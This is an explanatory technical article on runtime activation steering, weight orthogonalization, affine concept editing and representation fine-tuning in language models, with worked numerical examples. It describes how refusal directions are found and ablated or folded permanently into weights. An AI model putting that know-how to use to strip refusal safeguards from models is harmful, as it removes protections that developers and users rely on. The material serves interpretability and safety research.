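# Runtime activation steering and permanent weight changes: what lasts and what each costs

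## What it means to change a model at run time or in its weights

Activation steering and weight editing are two ways of changing how a trained neural network behaves. Steering alters the numbers the network computes while it runs and leaves its files unchanged, while weight editing rewrites the files. Researchers use both on large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, to shorten answers, shift their sentiment, make a model decline more or fewer requests, or shorten its written reasoning. The two methods can produce the same behaviour at first, but their effects can differ later, when someone trains the model further, compresses it, moves it to other software or publishes its weights.

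### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in a file and stay the same for every user and prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Here, "an activation" means the vector (list of numbers) that a network computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word.

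Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector called an embedding, passes it through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it.

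The residual stream is the running total of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. In large models, the stream can have tens of thousands of numbers per token.

Steering works because of this additive design. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so every layer above can read a vector that an engineer adds halfway up the stack. They also show that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions in the stream, since there is no special reason to expect "brevity" or "politeness" to correspond to a single coordinate.

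### Finding a direction

A direction is a unit vector in activation space along which some concept or behaviour varies. The linear representation hypothesis is that such directions exist for many concepts. It has known exceptions (models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle), but steering only needs it to be roughly true.

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, take one set of prompts that bring out a behaviour, D⁺, and another set that do not, D⁻. They record the activation h at the last token of the user's message and compute, for each layer,

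v = (mean of h over D⁺) − (mean of h over D⁻), and then d = v / ‖v‖.

The second step scales v to length 1. They then choose among the layers' directions by heuristics.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two prompts that ask for brief answers give (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two that ask for long answers give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means, v, is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt has activation (2, 1), whose component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. An engineer who wants a briefer answer can add 5d, which moves the activation to (5, 5) and raises the component to 7. This addition is what most people mean by a steering vector. To remove the brevity signal instead, the engineer can subtract 2d, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the component along d to zero. This removal is called directional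 ablation.

The method picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, wanted or not. Glass and colleagues built their brevity direction from prompts that explicitly asked for brief answers, so the vector may also encode the presence of an instruction. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the groups of examples, the token positions and the normalization rule together determine the resulting direction. *VIAS* (2026), which covers steering a model towards several values at once, notes that different values can yield similar vectors, and when these lie along one axis, no reweighting of them produces a new direction.

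### An intervention on something like a goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) targeted something closer to a goal than length or tone, in a much simpler network than a language model. Another team had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, the kind common in image recognition. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

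Halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. To test whether the channels affected the network's choice of move, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

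Setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5 often made the mouse walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese, without changing any weights. But some locations were hard to steer to, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

They also built a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did nothing.

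A cautious reading is that the edit did not change the network's goal. On this reading, the 11 channels hold the cheese's location, and the edit gave the network a false location without changing its tendency to go to the cheese. The reported results partly support this, since subtracting the cheese vector often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The failure of adding the vector also fits, because a vector that set the strength of a desire would be expected to work in both directions, although a mouse already set on the cheese leaves little room for improvement. Under either reading, the experiment supports the claim that the edit redirected behaviour that looked goal-directed.

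Later results are mixed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changing an agent's internal representation of its plan made it solve puzzle levels by a worse route that the experimenters had chosen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated a grid. The positions of the agent and the goal could be found in the model's activations, but simply swapping activations did not reliably change what it did. Most of the work on how long such changes last concerns traits like brevity, sentiment and refusal, so it gives little support for conclusions about goals in any stronger sense.

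### Four ways to make the change

The simplest way to change a model at run time is with a hook, which is code that reads or changes activations during a run. In PyTorch, a neural network library, a forward hook is a function that receives a module's output and can return a replacement. Registering the hook returns a handle, and calling `remove()` on the handle removes the hook. For steering, the hook adds the vector or removes the component at each step as the model generates text.

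An embedded edit puts the same operation into the weights. For some hooks, a short calculation gives new matrices that produce the steered activations without a hook or any training. The best-known case is weight orthogonalization, which removes a direction d by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they write nothing along d.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function that changes activations at chosen layers and token positions while the model's own weights stay frozen. An optimizer finds the intervention using examples of the desired output, whereas ordinary steering computes it by subtracting average activations.

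In steering distillation, an engineer runs the model with the hook on, then trains the weights until the model behaves the same way with the hook off. The training can update every weight, or it can use LoRA, which learns a compact change to the weight matrices. A LoRA can stay in a separate file or be merged into the weights.

| Form | Stored item | Who applies it | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
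| Hook | A vector, its layer and its strength, next to unchanged weights | Whoever runs the model, on every forward pass | Remove the hook or set its strength to zero |
| Embedded edit | Altered weight matrices | The editor, once; later users just load the model | Go back to the original weights |
| ReFT | The small function's parameters, next to unchanged weights | Whoever runs the model, at the chosen layers and positions | Run the model without the function |
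| Steering distillation | Weights altered by training, or a separate LoRA | The trainer, once; later users just load the model | Go back to the earlier weights, or detach an unmerged LoRA |

A developer who kept a copy of the original weights can easily restore them. Someone who has only the edited file can reverse some edits but not others. If the editor doubled the component along a known direction, halving it restores the original, but if the editor removed the component entirely, the matrices no longer contain the information needed to restore it.

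The hook and ReFT work only if the person running the model has the extra file, has software that allows access to activations, and chooses to use both.

### Weights, inputs and activations

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sort all methods of adapting a trained model by what they modify. Fine-tuning modifies weights, which in their metaphor reshapes the landscape of possible behaviours. Prompting modifies the input, which changes the starting point. Steering modifies activations, which deflects the path without changing the landscape. They argue that steering is a method of adaptation, although researchers first used it as a probe for studying how models work. They define adaptation as anything that systematically and reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet a new requirement, whatever the mechanism.

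Ostermann and colleagues compare the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, how much data and computation they need, and how well they spare unrelated behaviour. The criterion closest to durability is reversibility, which is how far a change can be undone or adjusted without lasting side effects on the model. Steering rates well on reversibility, and full fine-tuning rates badly. They based these ratings on earlier papers rather than new experiments, and call them indicative rather than definitive. They say researchers rarely test reversibility because the answer often looks obvious.

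The scheme clearly classifies three of the four forms. Hooks and ReFT are activation methods (ReFT appears under steering, among methods that learn the intervention by optimization), and distillation is a weight method. The embedded edit has features of both. An engineer finds it in activation space and can describe it entirely as an operation on activations, but the user receives a changed weight file and can't switch the edit off. How long a change lasts depends more on where it is stored than on where it acts.

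Changing weights and shifting activations are also hard to separate mathematically. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an equivalence between them, but only to first order, so it applies to small changes and may break down for large ones.

### Three meanings of "survive"

Whether a change survives later treatment of the model is really three questions, and they have different tests.

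Whether a change has lasted can be split into three questions. The first is whether the stored change is still present. For an embedded edit, this means that the edited matrices still write as much, or as little, along the direction d as they did just after the edit. For a hook or a ReFT function, it means that the file and the code to apply it are still in place. The second is whether the direction still controls the behaviour, which can be tested by adding or removing the component along d in the current model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The third is whether the behaviour itself persists, which can be tested by running the model on suitable prompts and comparing it with both the original model and the freshly edited one.

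An edit can remain in a model's weights after its effect on behaviour has disappeared. Suppose a model's answers are 150 − 50c tokens long, where c is the component of its activations along a brevity direction. Normally c is 1, so answers are 100 tokens long. A developer edits the weights to double c, and answers fall to 50 tokens. A customer then fine-tunes the model on long, chatty replies. This training leaves the edited matrices unchanged, so c is still 2, but it changes the later layers so that answer length becomes 200 − 50c. Answers return to 100 tokens.

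In that version the direction still controls length, since raising c to 3 would bring answers down to 50 tokens again. Training might equally have made the later layers ignore c and produce 100 tokens regardless. The edit would still be in the file, but applying the same steering again would have no effect. Or the customer's data might have favoured short replies, and the later layers might have learned to produce 50 tokens whatever c is. Answers would then still be short, but no longer because of the edit.

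Inspecting the weights cannot distinguish these outcomes, and testing only answer length would miss the difference between the original edit and the last case. Glass and colleagues measured both the weights and the behaviour, and found real models in which fine-tuning had largely undone the behaviour while barely changing the edit. They guess that the old direction had stopped controlling the behaviour, but they did not test this by steering those models along it again.

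## Which runtime interventions can be written exactly into weights

Comparing how long runtime hooks and weight edits last is fair only if both initially have the same effect. A weight edit can reproduce some hooks exactly, on every input. No weights in the same architecture can reproduce the others, so a weight edit can only approximate them.

Only some runtime interventions can be written exactly into weights, because a weight matrix can compute only an affine function. It takes an input z and returns Wz, or Wz + b if the layer has a bias, which is a fixed vector b. It applies the same function to every token, stores nothing about earlier tokens and acts only on the input of its own block. A hook is ordinary code, so it has none of these limits. When an intervention can be folded into the weights exactly, the fold works for an intervention of any size, unlike the first-order equivalence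 in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*.

### Five kinds of hook

Let h be an activation and r a unit direction. The number rᵀh is the component of h along r, and the vector r(rᵀh) is the part of h that lies along r. The table shows what each hook does to the activation (2, 1) from the brevity example, with r = (0.6, 0.8) as before.

| Hook | New activation | (2, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | h + cv | (5, 5), if cv = (3, 4) |
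| Directional ablation | h − r(rᵀh) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Amplification | h + λr(rᵀh) | (2.6, 1.8), if λ = 0.5 |
| Ablation to a mean | h − r(rᵀh) + mr | (1.64, 0.52), if m = 1.4 |
| Conditional addition | h + cv if h passes a test, otherwise h | (5, 5) or (2, 1) |

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* calls its version of constant addition Activation Addition (ActAdd). It needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The steering vector is the difference between their activations at one layer, and c sets its strength. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), from Rimsky and colleagues, uses the difference between two average activations instead. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that a weakness of this kind of steering is that it adds the same amount whether or not the activation already shows plenty of the behaviour.

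Hooks that scale the existing component avoid that problem. Setting λ to −1 in the amplification formula removes the component entirely (ablation), and values between −1 and 0 remove part of it. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses this formula because prompts trigger social bias to different degrees, so a constant correction would over-correct some and under-correct others. However, scaling can't create a signal, because a component of zero stays zero for any λ.

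### From ablation to an edited matrix

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prove in an appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one form of ablation can be written exactly into the weights. They were studying how chat models refuse requests, but the proof holds for any unit direction r. Their runtime hook removes the component along r from the residual stream at every token in every layer, once after the attention block writes to the stream and again after the MLP block does.

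Take one matrix W that writes to the stream. Let x be the stream just before the write and t the vector that W receives from the rest of its block. Without a hook, the stream afterwards is x + Wt. The hook subtracts the component along r:

(x + Wt) − r rᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t.

The same hook also ran after the previous write, so x has no component along r left and rᵀx = 0. The first bracket is therefore just x, and the result is

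x + W′t, where W′ = W − r rᵀW.

This is weight orthogonalization. The edited matrix W′ writes exactly what the original matrix and the hook would have left in the stream together.

The argument also requires t to be the same in both models. Once the embedding matrix is edited too, both models start with the same stream. The first block therefore computes the same t in both and writes the same result, so the second block also reads the same stream, and so on through the last block. The two models then give every next token the same probability, apart from rounding error.

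The correction r rᵀW has rank one because it is the column r multiplied by the row rᵀW. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 8,192 numbers can therefore describe a change to almost 17 million weights. The change adds no computation when the model runs.

A small case shows both why the edit works and how it can go wrong. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) again, let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and let t = (2, 1). The edited matrix is

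W′ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36],

with the semicolon separating its rows. It turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), the same answer as the hook gives.

Now suppose the stream already holds (1, 0) when this block writes. The sum is (3, 1), its component along r is 2.6, and a hook that removes this component leaves (1.44, −1.08). Editing only W gives (1, 0) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, −0.6), which still has a component of 0.6 along r. That component comes from (1, 0), and an edit to W can't remove it because (1, 0) isn't part of W's output. The editor also has to edit whichever matrix wrote (1, 0). That matrix then writes (0.64, −0.48) instead, and the total is (1.44, −1.08), the same as with the hook.

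The edit has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues list the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks. Output biases need the same edit, b′ = b − r rᵀb, because an unedited bias would add the same component back for every token. If the edit misses a matrix, the model still runs without an error message, but some of the direction remains.

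Some models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens. Editing the embedding in such a model also edits the scoring step, which the hook leaves alone. The final normalization usually rescales each coordinate separately and can bring back a little of r just before scoring, so the hook and the edit can differ slightly. Keeping an unedited copy of the matrix for scoring removes this difference.

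### Why amplification is less simple

Glass and colleagues use the same construction to amplify a direction, with W′ = W + λr rᵀW, and to partially suppress one. The weight change matches the runtime intervention exactly when h is the output of a single matrix, as their derivation assumes. The match isn't exact for a hook that scales the component along r of the whole residual stream at each layer, which might be a natural way to write the code.

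Unlike the weight edit, a hook applied at every layer has a compounding effect. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a model has 32 layers. The hook multiplies the embedding's component by 1.1 at each layer, for a total factor of about 21, while the edited embedding matrix multiplies it by 1.1 once. Partial removal also compounds. With λ = −0.5, the repeated hook leaves almost none of the embedding's component, while the edit leaves half.

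Full ablation avoids this because removing a component twice is the same as removing it once. Apart from λ = 0, it is the only setting at which a hook on the stream and a hook on each block's output give the same result. At partial strengths, copying the λ tuned for a stream hook into the weights will produce a different model. When Glass and colleagues amplified brevity, they chose separate strengths for different layers after an early trial with λ = 1 throughout produced degenerate text.

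### Constant additions and biases

Many networks have biases, which can absorb a constant addition to the activations. If a block writes Wt + b to the stream and the hook adds cv afterwards, replacing b with b + cv has the same effect. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes its vectors as "virtual bias terms". Glass and colleagues also say that a constant addition "cannot be absorbed into weights", since it doesn't depend on the activation. This is right only for weight matrices alone, because a matrix without a bias turns a zero input into a zero output and so can't add a fixed vector to every input.

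Adding a constant vector to the residual stream can be written into the weights by changing one bias at a single layer, because the addition doesn't depend on what the stream already holds. The model must already have a bias there to change. Ablation doesn't need biases, but it requires editing matrices throughout the model.

Many current language models lack a bias term. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Transmuting prompts into weights* with Google's Gemma 3, whose MLP blocks end in a matrix with no bias. An engineer can add a bias, but the weight file then has an extra entry that the loading software must support.

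A matrix can store a constant without a bias if some part of its input never changes. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) explains that a bias is equivalent to a column of weights multiplied by an input that is always 1. Real activations seldom contain an exact constant, but they can contain something nearly constant, which makes an approximate fold possible.

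The embedding table is an exception, because adding cv to every token's entry puts the vector into the stream exactly, before the first layer and without a bias term. Whether this is useful depends on the behaviour. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, an ActAdd vector for the topic of weddings worked when added at the first layer, worked better at later layers up to layer 6, and worked less well after that. Moving a layer-6 vector to the embedding also changes the intervention, because the first five layers then process the vector too.

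Even with a bias available, a runtime intervention can be folded into the weights only if it applies the same operation to every token. ActAdd in its original form doesn't meet this condition, because it adds its vector only at the beginning of the user's prompt, whereas a bias acts on every token in the prompt and the answer. For the same reason, a vector that switches on only when the model starts to reply can't be folded in. Neither can LoReFT, a trained form of ReFT whose function is affine but runs only at chosen positions. A constant added at every position, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiments with addition, can be folded in.

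### Ablation at one layer

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* ablates only at the layer its vector came from. This cannot be written exactly into the weights of a standard transformer, even though it seems like a smaller change than ablating everywhere.

In the derivation, the hook leaves (x − r rᵀx) + (W − r rᵀW)t. The first bracket no longer simplifies to x, because nothing has removed the component along r from x beforehand. The term r rᵀx still has to be subtracted from the running total, but the running total passes from one block to the next along a path with no weights on it. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) finds the same difficulty with a more general kind of steering and concludes that such steering usually has to stay in the running code.

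Editing other matrices doesn't exactly reproduce a hook that removes the component along r at one layer. If the editor orthogonalizes everything below the chosen layer against r, the component is gone when the stream reaches that layer, but the lower blocks have also been reading a stream without it and will have computed something else. If the editor changes the matrices above the chosen layer so that input along r has no effect on them, this also cancels the effect on them of whatever later blocks write along r, which the hook would have let through. The edited model may well behave much like the hooked one, but this has to be measured because it doesn't follow from the algebra.

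### Ablation to a mean instead of zero

Ablation sets the component along r to zero, and Marshall and colleagues ask why zero should mean that a behaviour is absent. Typical activations can lie far from the origin. If a model's activations have a component of about 1.4 on prompts that don't bring out the behaviour, then zero is an unusual value that the later layers may never have met in training. Their method, affine concept editing (ACE), moves the component to the average over those prompts:

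h′ = h − r(rᵀh) + r(rᵀμ⁻) + αv,

where μ⁻ is the mean activation without the behaviour, μ⁺ the mean with it, and v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. At α = 0 every activation gets the average component of the prompts without the behaviour, and at α = 1 the average of those with it. In the toy example μ⁻ = (1, 1) and μ⁺ = (4, 5), so (2, 1) goes to (1.64, 0.52) at α = 0, with component 1.4. At α = 1 its component is 6.4.

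Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten models by measuring how often each refused requests. In Llama 3 8B, α controlled refusal much more consistently across prompts than the strength of a CAA vector did. Control wasn't perfect, and the best settings were −0.5 and 1.5 rather than 0 and 1. The clearest case for the correction came from Hermes Eagle, a recurrent RWKV model. Plain ablation made it produce strings of digits and fragments, while ACE at α = 0 left its text coherent. This result shows that zero can be a bad target, though one model is too few to tell how often it is.

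ACE as tested acts at one layer's output, so it has the single-layer problem. A version that acts at every layer can be written exactly into weights, without biases if the target m is the same at every layer. The edit orthogonalizes every matrix that writes to the residual stream against the direction r, then adds mr to each token's embedding. Since no later layer writes along r, the component along r stays at m. If the target changes between layers, which is likely when it comes from measured averages, each change needs a bias to supply the difference.

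### Normalization after a block

Transformers rescale activations to keep them in a manageable range. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. In most models, each block normalizes the vector it reads from the residual stream. The derivation still holds, because the hooked and edited models have the same stream and therefore normalize the same vector.

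Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize what a block writes, so the stream receives Norm(Wt) instead of Wt. Editing W then no longer matches the hook exactly, even in the simplest case where all the learned scales are 1. If W is the identity matrix and t = (2, 1), normalization gives about (1.26, 0.63), and a hook that then removes the component along r leaves (0.51, −0.38). The edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6), which normalization scales up to (1.13, −0.85). This vector points in the same direction as the hook's result but is more than twice as long, because normalization rescales the output after the edit has shortened it.

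Unequal scales add a second error. They multiply some coordinates more than others, which can reintroduce a component along r after it has been removed. An editor can prevent this by orthogonalizing W against a rescaled r, with each coordinate multiplied by its learned scale. The block then writes nothing along r, but its output still differs from the hook's.

With thousands of coordinates instead of two, removing one direction usually shortens a vector only slightly, so the stretching is slight too. It could be larger in a block that writes mostly along r. In these models the edit is an approximation, and an editor should compare the edited model's outputs with those produced by the hook before treating the two methods as interchangeable.

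### Conditional steering

Some hooks look at the activation before deciding whether to act. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted rules such as "if the input is not about legal advice, then refuse". They use two vectors: a behaviour vector v, which is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c, which comes from contrasting prompts that do and don't meet the condition. The hook is

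h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv.

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align, regardless of their length. The function f returns 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In some layers it instead returns 1 when the similarity is below θ. A search finds the combination of layers, thresholds and directions of comparison that works best. As written, the formula ignores sign, so an activation pointing directly away from c counts as a perfect match.

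No matrix, with or without a bias, can reproduce a hook that adds a behaviour vector only when an activation's cosine similarity to a condition vector c exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose c = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 0.8. The hook adds the behaviour vector to the activation (2, 1), whose similarity is 0.89, but not to (2, 0), whose similarity is 0.6. An affine function maps the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs, so if it matched the hook on these two activations, it would add half the vector to their midpoint, (2, 0.5). The hook adds nothing there, because the similarity is only 0.78.

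Lee and colleagues' hook also keeps state across forward passes. Once the condition holds, the hook adds the behaviour vector on every later pass, whatever the later activations are. A bias can't reproduce this because it stores no information about earlier tokens.

A transformer has the parts for such a switch. MLP blocks have a nonlinear step between their two layers of weights, so one unit could respond to c and write v, and attention could carry the result to later tokens. But such a unit turns on gradually instead of at a threshold, and in a finished model every unit is already in use. Getting this behaviour into the weights therefore requires training, and the result will be approximate.

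### Steering that adapts and still folds in

Between a fixed vector and a conditional rule there is room for hooks that respond to the activation smoothly, and Zhu and Khalili worked out how many of them fit into a weight matrix. WAQS stands for Weight Absorption for Quadratic probing and affine Steering. It starts from a probe, a small classifier that reads an activation x and scores it for some concept, such as truthfulness:

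f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + q,

where P is a symmetric matrix, p a vector and q a number. To steer, the hook moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is the gradient 2Px + p. The steered activation is

x′ = x + α(2Px + p) = (I + 2αP)x + αp,

with I the identity matrix and α the strength. The score is curved but its gradient is affine, so the hook can respond to each activation and still fit into a matrix and a bias. If the steering happens right after a layer that computes Wz + b, the new weights are (I + 2αP)W and the new bias is (I + 2αP)b + αp. If it happens right before such a layer, they are W(I + 2αP) and b + αWp.

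They also prove that steering along the gradient of a smooth score is affine only if the score is a polynomial of degree two or less, because no other smooth score has a gradient that changes at a constant rate. Steering with a cubic score, or with a neural network as the probe, therefore can't be written exactly into the weights and needs a hook that runs on every forward pass.

The simpler hooks are special cases. Setting P to zero leaves a constant addition. Setting α = 1, P = −½r rᵀ and p = mr gives ablation to the value m, and m = 0 gives plain ablation. Zhu and Khalili show that if activations with and without the concept follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with different spreads, the best probe is quadratic, and it pulls an activation towards one average and pushes it away from the other. If the spreads are the same, the pull is a constant. If the spreads are also equal in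 every direction, that constant is the difference between the means.

For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a full matrix P has almost 17 million entries, too many to fit reliably from a small set of examples. Zhu and Khalili therefore restrict P to low rank, often rank one.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they steered the output of one attention head in Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well with uninformative answers. WAQS scored 20.4%, a difference-in-means vector 18.8% and a linear probe 13.3%. Replacing the adaptive direction with its own average lowered the WAQS score to 13.5%, so its advantage over the linear probe seems to come from adapting to each activation. The gain over difference in means is modest. On the main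 multiple-choice score the two methods' error ranges overlap, and WAQS left the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

The fold is exact under two conditions. First, steering has to act on something a matrix produces or reads, such as the output of an attention head, because the residual stream itself also travels along a path that has no weights to edit. Second, the constant part αp needs a bias. Zhu and Khalili describe the result as a standard model file that runs without special code, but Llama-2 has no biases on its attention and MLP matrices, so an exact fold has to add one and the software has to accept it.

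### Folding a prompt into weights

Mazzawi and colleagues look for weights that make a model follow an instruction, such as "Sum the numbers:", when it is missing from the prompt. The required shift differs from token to token, but their method has to use a single matrix for all tokens.

For one token the fold is exact, by a result of Dherin and colleagues on which they build. Let a be the attention output for that token without the instruction, and a + δ the output with it. The shift δ then travels on by two routes, through the MLP and along the stream. Adding δ to the MLP's output bias takes care of the stream. For the other route, the MLP's first matrix W has to treat a as though it were a + δ, and adding the rank-one patch

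Δ = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

makes it do so, since (W + Δ)a = Wa + Wδ.

The next token has a different a and needs a different δ. Suppose W is the identity, a = (2, 1) and δ = (1, 0). The patched matrix correctly turns (2, 1) into (3, 1). But if the next token has a = (1, 2) and needs δ = (0, 1), the same patch adds (0.8, 0), which has the wrong size and direction.

Mazzawi and colleagues therefore choose the single patch that minimizes squared error over a set of examples. For the bias, this is the average of the individual shifts. That gives a reason for the common practice of subtracting mean activations, since the mean difference is the constant that imitates a prompt's effect with the least squared error, although squared error doesn't measure side effects. For the matrix, the best patch is a sum of rank-one matrices that standard least squares can compute. The researchers patch the layers from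 lowest to highest, running the model without the instruction each time, so that later patches can correct for earlier ones.

Gemma 3 requires a further approximation because its MLP has no output bias and the MLP's output is normalized before being added to the residual stream. Mazzawi and colleagues divide the desired shift by the normalization's learned scales, rescale it to match the length of the outputs the model produces with the instruction present, and fit a change to the MLP's last matrix that reproduces the result as closely as possible. The change must produce a constant shift from varying inputs, so it works to the extent that those inputs share a constant component.

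In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, how well this worked depended heavily on the task:

| Task | With the instruction | Patched, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

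The perfect arithmetic scores are the best over ten training steps on 20 test problems, so they slightly overstate performance. When rewriting toxic sentences, the patched model removed toxicity about as well as the prompted one (6.2% of its outputs were toxic, against 6.7%), but its outputs were less similar to the reference rewrites.

Accuracy on the dictionary fell from 91% to 43% when Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same entries in wordings they hadn't used to compute the patch. With a single entry, it stayed at 100%. They attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest tuning the fit to prevent it. Orthogonalization can't fail this way, because its identity holds for every input, however it is worded.

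## Learned interventions on representations

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) uses an optimizer to learn a runtime hook from examples. Despite its name, it doesn't change the model's weights. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *ReFT* as a replacement for LoRA.

### The LoReFT formula

Their main version, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

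The activation h has d numbers, and R is an r × d matrix whose rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other. These rows are the directions along which the hook can change h, and r is the rank. Rh gives the current components of h along these directions. Wh + b gives the components h should have instead, where W is a learned r × d matrix, not one of the model's own, and b is a list of r numbers. The bracket is the difference between the target and current components, and Rᵀ converts this difference into a vector of d numbers. The part of h at right angles to all r directions stays the same.

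In a rank-one example, R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, 0) and b = 3. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along R, and the target component is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 3 = 5. To make up the difference of 3, the hook adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and returns (3.8, 3.4), whose component along R is 5.

The unconditional hooks of the previous section are all special cases. With W = 0, the hook sets the component to b, which is plain ablation if b = 0 and mean ablation if b is the component's mean. With W = R, it adds a constant vector, and with W = (1 + λ)R and b = 0, it amplifies the component. A general W can also make the component's new value depend on other parts of the activation, which none of those hooks do. This flexibility requires at least twice as many learned parameters as a steering vector, according to the count in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). That paper treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive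 baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods.

During training, the optimizer adjusts R, W and b so that the hooked model gives higher probability to the example answers. To see which parts of the formula matter, Wu and colleagues retrained simpler versions on arithmetic word problems. In LLaMA-7B, average accuracy was 31.3% with a constant vector alone, 37.1% with the components set to constant values, and 42.6% with full LoReFT. The corresponding scores in LLaMA-13B were 39.5%, 47.4% and 49.6%. The simpler versions had half as many parameters and used settings tuned for the full version, so the gaps may be somewhat too large. Dropping only the "− Rh" term made almost no difference.

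### Where LoReFT acts and why it doesn't merge

LoReFT edits the residual stream at the output of selected layers, and only at the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The experimenter chooses the layers and the number of tokens by trial. For instruction-following, a search on LLaMA-7B selected rank 4, layers 3, 9, 18 and 24, and five tokens at each end. LoReFT affects the generated tokens only indirectly, because the model attends to the edited prompt tokens as it generates. Since the number of edited tokens is fixed, the added computation doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

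The function itself would merge easily. Rearranged, it is

h′ = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb,

which is affine. If it acted at every token, and on the output of a weight matrix, it would fold in the same way as Zhu and Khalili's hook. LoRA merges for much the same reason: it adds a low-rank function to a matrix's output at every token. Wu and colleagues also tested DiReFT, a version without the right-angle constraint or the subtraction, and describe it as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations at certain positions.

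LoReFT as published meets neither condition, and moving the hook to a matrix's output would still leave the problem that LoReFT edits only chosen positions. Suppose one prompt is "List three rivers in France" and another begins with the same words but continues for a page. A language model's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "France" are identical in the two prompts. LoReFT edits them in the short prompt, where "France" is among the last five tokens, but not in the long one. No set of weights can do both, because the same input would have to give two different outputs. If a template ended every prompt with the same words, those words would mark the end of the prompt, but an engineer would still have to train the weights towards the edited activations and accept an approximate match.

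### How LoReFT compared with LoRA

The original comparison used models that are now several generations old. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, average of eight sets | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense questions, average of eight sets | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, average of four sets | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 |
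| Arithmetic, average of four sets | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Instruction-following, wins against an older OpenAI model | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 |
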